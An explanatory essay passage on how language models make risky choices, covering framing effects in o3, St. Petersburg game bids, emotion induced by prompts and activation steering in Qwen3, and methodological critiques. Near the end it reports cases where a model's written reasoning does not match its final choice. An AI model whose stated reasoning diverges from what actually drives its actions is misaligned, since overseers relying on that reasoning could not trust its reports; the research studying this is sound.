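The options in each of Payne's scenarios had the same expected value, so something else had to decide the choice. In its printed replies to a dispute over territorial waters, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, calculated that negotiation, a proportionate naval response and a full military operation were each worth 0.5 points of territory. When the scenario was framed in terms of losses, o3 rejected negotiation because a settlement would concede half the area, and chose the naval response. When it was framed in terms of gains, o3 chose negotiation because the gain was guaranteed. Payne estimates that o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time in the military scenarios, but its choices there depended on the framing.

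Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation. When the models could say they were indifferent, o3 did so in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to pick one option, both took the risk-free one in every valid trial, whether the options were framed as gains or losses. Payne interprets this as an aversion to variance that the models added themselves. In one printed reply, o3 called the risk-free option "a natural tie-breaker".

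That reading is plausible, but the sure option was also labelled A₁, so a model that always broke ties by taking the first label would have made the same choices. Reordering the options would help distinguish the two explanations. The problems also seem to have specified a linear value function, because o3's solutions start from one. If so, o3's indifference shows that it solved the problem as stated, which is weaker evidence about its own preferences.

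Breaking ties this way satisfies the axioms if the model is indifferent and picks one option only because it has to answer. If it strictly prefers the less variable of two gambles with equal expected values, and otherwise goes by expected value, it satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence but violates continuity. For example, it ranks a sure $10 between a sure $20 and nothing, so continuity requires some chance of winning $20 to be exactly as good as the sure $10. But the model prefers the sure $10 when that chance is 50% or lower, and the gamble when it is any higher. The violation costs at most a fraction of a cent, so it matters more for the theory than for people using the model.

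### The St. Petersburg game

Another way to study a model's reasons is to change the problem and check whether its choices change as those reasons would predict. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, did this with 28 models and the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

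½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums to play, and expected utility theory can explain why. The square-root chooser from earlier sections would value the game at about $5.83.

Of the 28 models, 26 also gave small, finite bids at temperature 0.7, with a median of $10, and 25 did at temperature 0, with a median of $20. The researchers asked for only a number, so they had no explanations to read.

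They then limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected value to $21. Twenty dollars come from the 20 possible winning tosses, and the last dollar presumably comes from a prize of about $1 million for 20 tails in a row. With this limit, 26 models bid at the expected value at temperature 0.7, and 25 did at temperature 0.

These answers and the earlier ones each look sensible alone, but no single set of preferences fits both. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so the original dominates it and nobody should offer more for the shortened game. Yet the median bid for the original game at temperature 0.7 was only $10, which implies that at least 11 of the 28 models raised their bids when the game got worse. These models probably follow expected value when it is finite and fall back on a conventional modest sum when it is infinite.

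Huang and colleagues also asked the models to bid on 100 plays, with bids capped at $100. Around half of the models bid the full $100. Changing the player's wealth from $100 to $10,000 often had little or no consistent effect on bids. Under Bernoulli's formula, this change raises the most a player should pay from about $8 to about $14, so a consistent chooser might raise the bid only modestly. The models often bid less when asked to answer as a human would, and also after instruction tuning, but most of the patterns across the different versions of the game remained.

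The experiment shows why a cautious answer is weak evidence of a cautious preference. A researcher who tested only the original game might have concluded that these models were about as risk averse as people. However, the experiment did not compare thinking with answering immediately.

### Fear in the prompt and in the activations

Tak and colleagues interfered with the decision process more directly, by inducing emotions in two ways. One was a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a person feeling, for example, fear, and listed thoughts such a person might have. The other left the prompt alone and changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The researchers used emotional and neutral texts to find a direction v in the activations that corresponds to an emotion. While the model wrote, they replaced each activation h in selected layers with

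h + k × v/‖v‖,

where k sets the strength and ‖v‖ is the length of v. In Qwen3-4B they changed two layers and mostly used a k between 20 and 40.

The table shows how fear affected Qwen3-4B with thinking on, using the utility exponent ρ and the loss-aversion ratio λ described earlier.

| | No emotion | Fear in the prompt | Fear in the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure amount or gamble | Switches where the expected values are equal | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but still responds to expected value |
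| Utility exponent ρ | About 1 | Lower and unstable | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as k rises |
| Loss-aversion ratio λ | About 1 | Often impossible to estimate, because the model rejects nearly every coin flip | Rises to about 1.5 as k rises |

Changing the activations had gradual effects. If the model weighted probabilities accurately, a ρ of 0.8 would lower the value it placed on a 50% chance of $20 from $10 to about $8.40. The effect of the prompt was much harder to control, and even a mild description of fear could stop the model from gambling. But at high strengths, the activation method made the model's choices less responsive to expected value.

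The two methods sometimes had opposite effects. In people, sadness tends to weaken the preference for known odds. Adding sadness to Qwen3-4B's activations did the same, but asking for sadness in the prompt slightly strengthened the preference. Neither method corrected the model's tendency to offer more for an object than it would accept to sell it. Adding disgust to the activations widened that gap from $2.72 to $6.02.

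Refusing every gamble can be consistent, as the square-root chooser showed. Someone who rejected all the coin flips, including one that won $14 or lost $5, would need a λ above 2.8, which the axioms allow. Emotion could therefore have changed what the models preferred without making their choices inconsistent.

Tak and colleagues repeated their axiom tests under anger, joy, sadness and fear. The scores fell modestly with both methods, and fell further as the emotion got stronger, so emotion did disrupt consistency somewhat. But the questions on continuity and independence still included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, which may have counteracted the emotion and kept the scores higher. The tests also penalise indecision and position bias, and fear might increase either one without making the model's underlying preferences less coherent.

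Tak and colleagues print a clearer example of a failure in reasoning. Qwen3-4B had to judge whether it was morally better to save one life for certain or to take an action with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option always saves more people, so it dominates the first. When prompted to show fear, the model correctly calculated that the second option saves an average of 3.5 lives, then wrote that its answer should reflect the fear and chose to save one. When prompted to show anger, it did the same calculation and chose the better option.

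The fearful answer resembles the replies in which the model followed a story over the expected value, because the model had the right number and set it aside. This may not show that anything like an emotion affected its judgment. The model repeatedly referred to the instruction to pretend in its reasoning, so it may have been playing the role it was given. Tak and colleagues describe this as thinking about emotion, and contrast it with the emotional tone that appears in the reasoning when they change the activations.

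Changing the activations can also confuse the model. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow with fear added at a strength of 100. It wrote that it was shaking, lost track of whether it was supposed to pick the better or the worse option, and kept repeating the question. It eventually answered $100 today. Its reasoning gives little sign that it weighed the two amounts, although the choice looks cautious.

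### Whether thinking amplifies emotion

Tak and colleagues argue that the process that makes models more rational also makes them more sensitive to emotion, because a thinking model can use its reasoning to justify the emotion it has been given. If they are right, turning thinking on could make a model more consistent in ordinary use but easier to manipulate.

The results with thinking off support part of this claim. Adding anger to the activations of thinking models tended to make them assign more blame and recommend harsher punishment in legal cases, as anger does in people. Without thinking, the effect was weaker, absent or reversed in some models. Sadness made thinking models give more money away, but its effect on non-thinking models was less consistent. Emotion sometimes moved non-thinking models in the expected direction when they chose between a sure amount and a gamble, but their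 choices often barely responded to expected value in the first place.

Other results fit the claim less well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Sadness and disgust made most models, thinking or not, reject unfair offers more often. Sadness also made models more supportive of policy proposals than anger did, which was among the most consistent effects across the model families. Emotion can therefore affect choices without written reasoning. The evidence suggests that thinking makes these effects more regular, but it is less clear that it makes them larger.

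The researchers measured effects with Hedges' g, which complicates the comparison because it divides the change in the average answer by the spread of the answers. Suppose an emotion lowers the share of gambles from 50% to 40% in one mode and from 98% to 88% in the other. Both changes are ten points, but g is about 0.2 in the first mode and 0.4 in the second, because answers in the second vary less. Thinking often makes answers vary less, so it could raise g even if the emotion changed the same share of choices.

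The size of the intervention also differs. The researchers changed the activations for every token the model generated. Thinking might increase the number of tokens from a few to hundreds, so the same k would affect far more of them. A fairer comparison would keep thinking on while varying the number of affected tokens, and report changes in percentage points alongside g.

### How far the reasoning explains the choice

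In an initial test on Qwen3-4B, Tak and colleagues changed the activations only while the model was thinking. In several tasks, the choices shifted about as much as when they also changed the activations while the model wrote its answer. They conclude that much of the effect passes through the reasoning.

This is good evidence that what happens during thinking affects the choice, but it doesn't show that the written words cause the effect. A language model stores internal results for each earlier token and uses them to produce the next one, so results altered during thinking could influence the answer directly, regardless of the text. Researchers could check this by copying the fearful reasoning into an unaltered model and having it answer. If the choice still shifted, the words would be enough to cause the effect.

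Even without interference, the reasoning may not match the answer. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that it had no preferences and could not receive money. After going back and forth, it concluded that it "should respond with Indifferent", but then chose the $30 option.

The answer was better than the conclusion reached in the reasoning, since $30 dominates $20. Someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong choice and might have concluded that the model failed to recognise an obvious improvement. The example shows that a model can write out a conclusion and then not follow it, even with greedy decoding, which rules out sampling noise as the reason. One example can't show how often this happens.

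Mikaelson and colleagues are similarly cautious about the replies they coded, noting that a model's explanation may or may not give the real reasons for its choice. Their strongest result depends less on this than it might seem, because when a reply states the correct expected value and the model then chooses against it, the model evidently had the number available. It is much less certain that the story caused the choice, even when the model wrote that it did.

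A model that can calculate an expected value internally may write out a calculation that doesn't affect its choice, or omit the consideration that determined the choice.

A more direct test would be to edit the calculation. Suppose a model has to choose between a sure $11 and a 50% chance of $20. Researchers could let it reason, change the expected value it wrote for the gamble from $10 to $12, and have it continue. If it then chose the gamble, its choice would depend on the written number. If it still took the $11 without correcting the figure, it would probably be relying on something it had worked out elsewhere. The same test on the pension question, with the 5.9% corrected to 2.8%, could show whether Opus 5 chose the risky fund because of its mistake.
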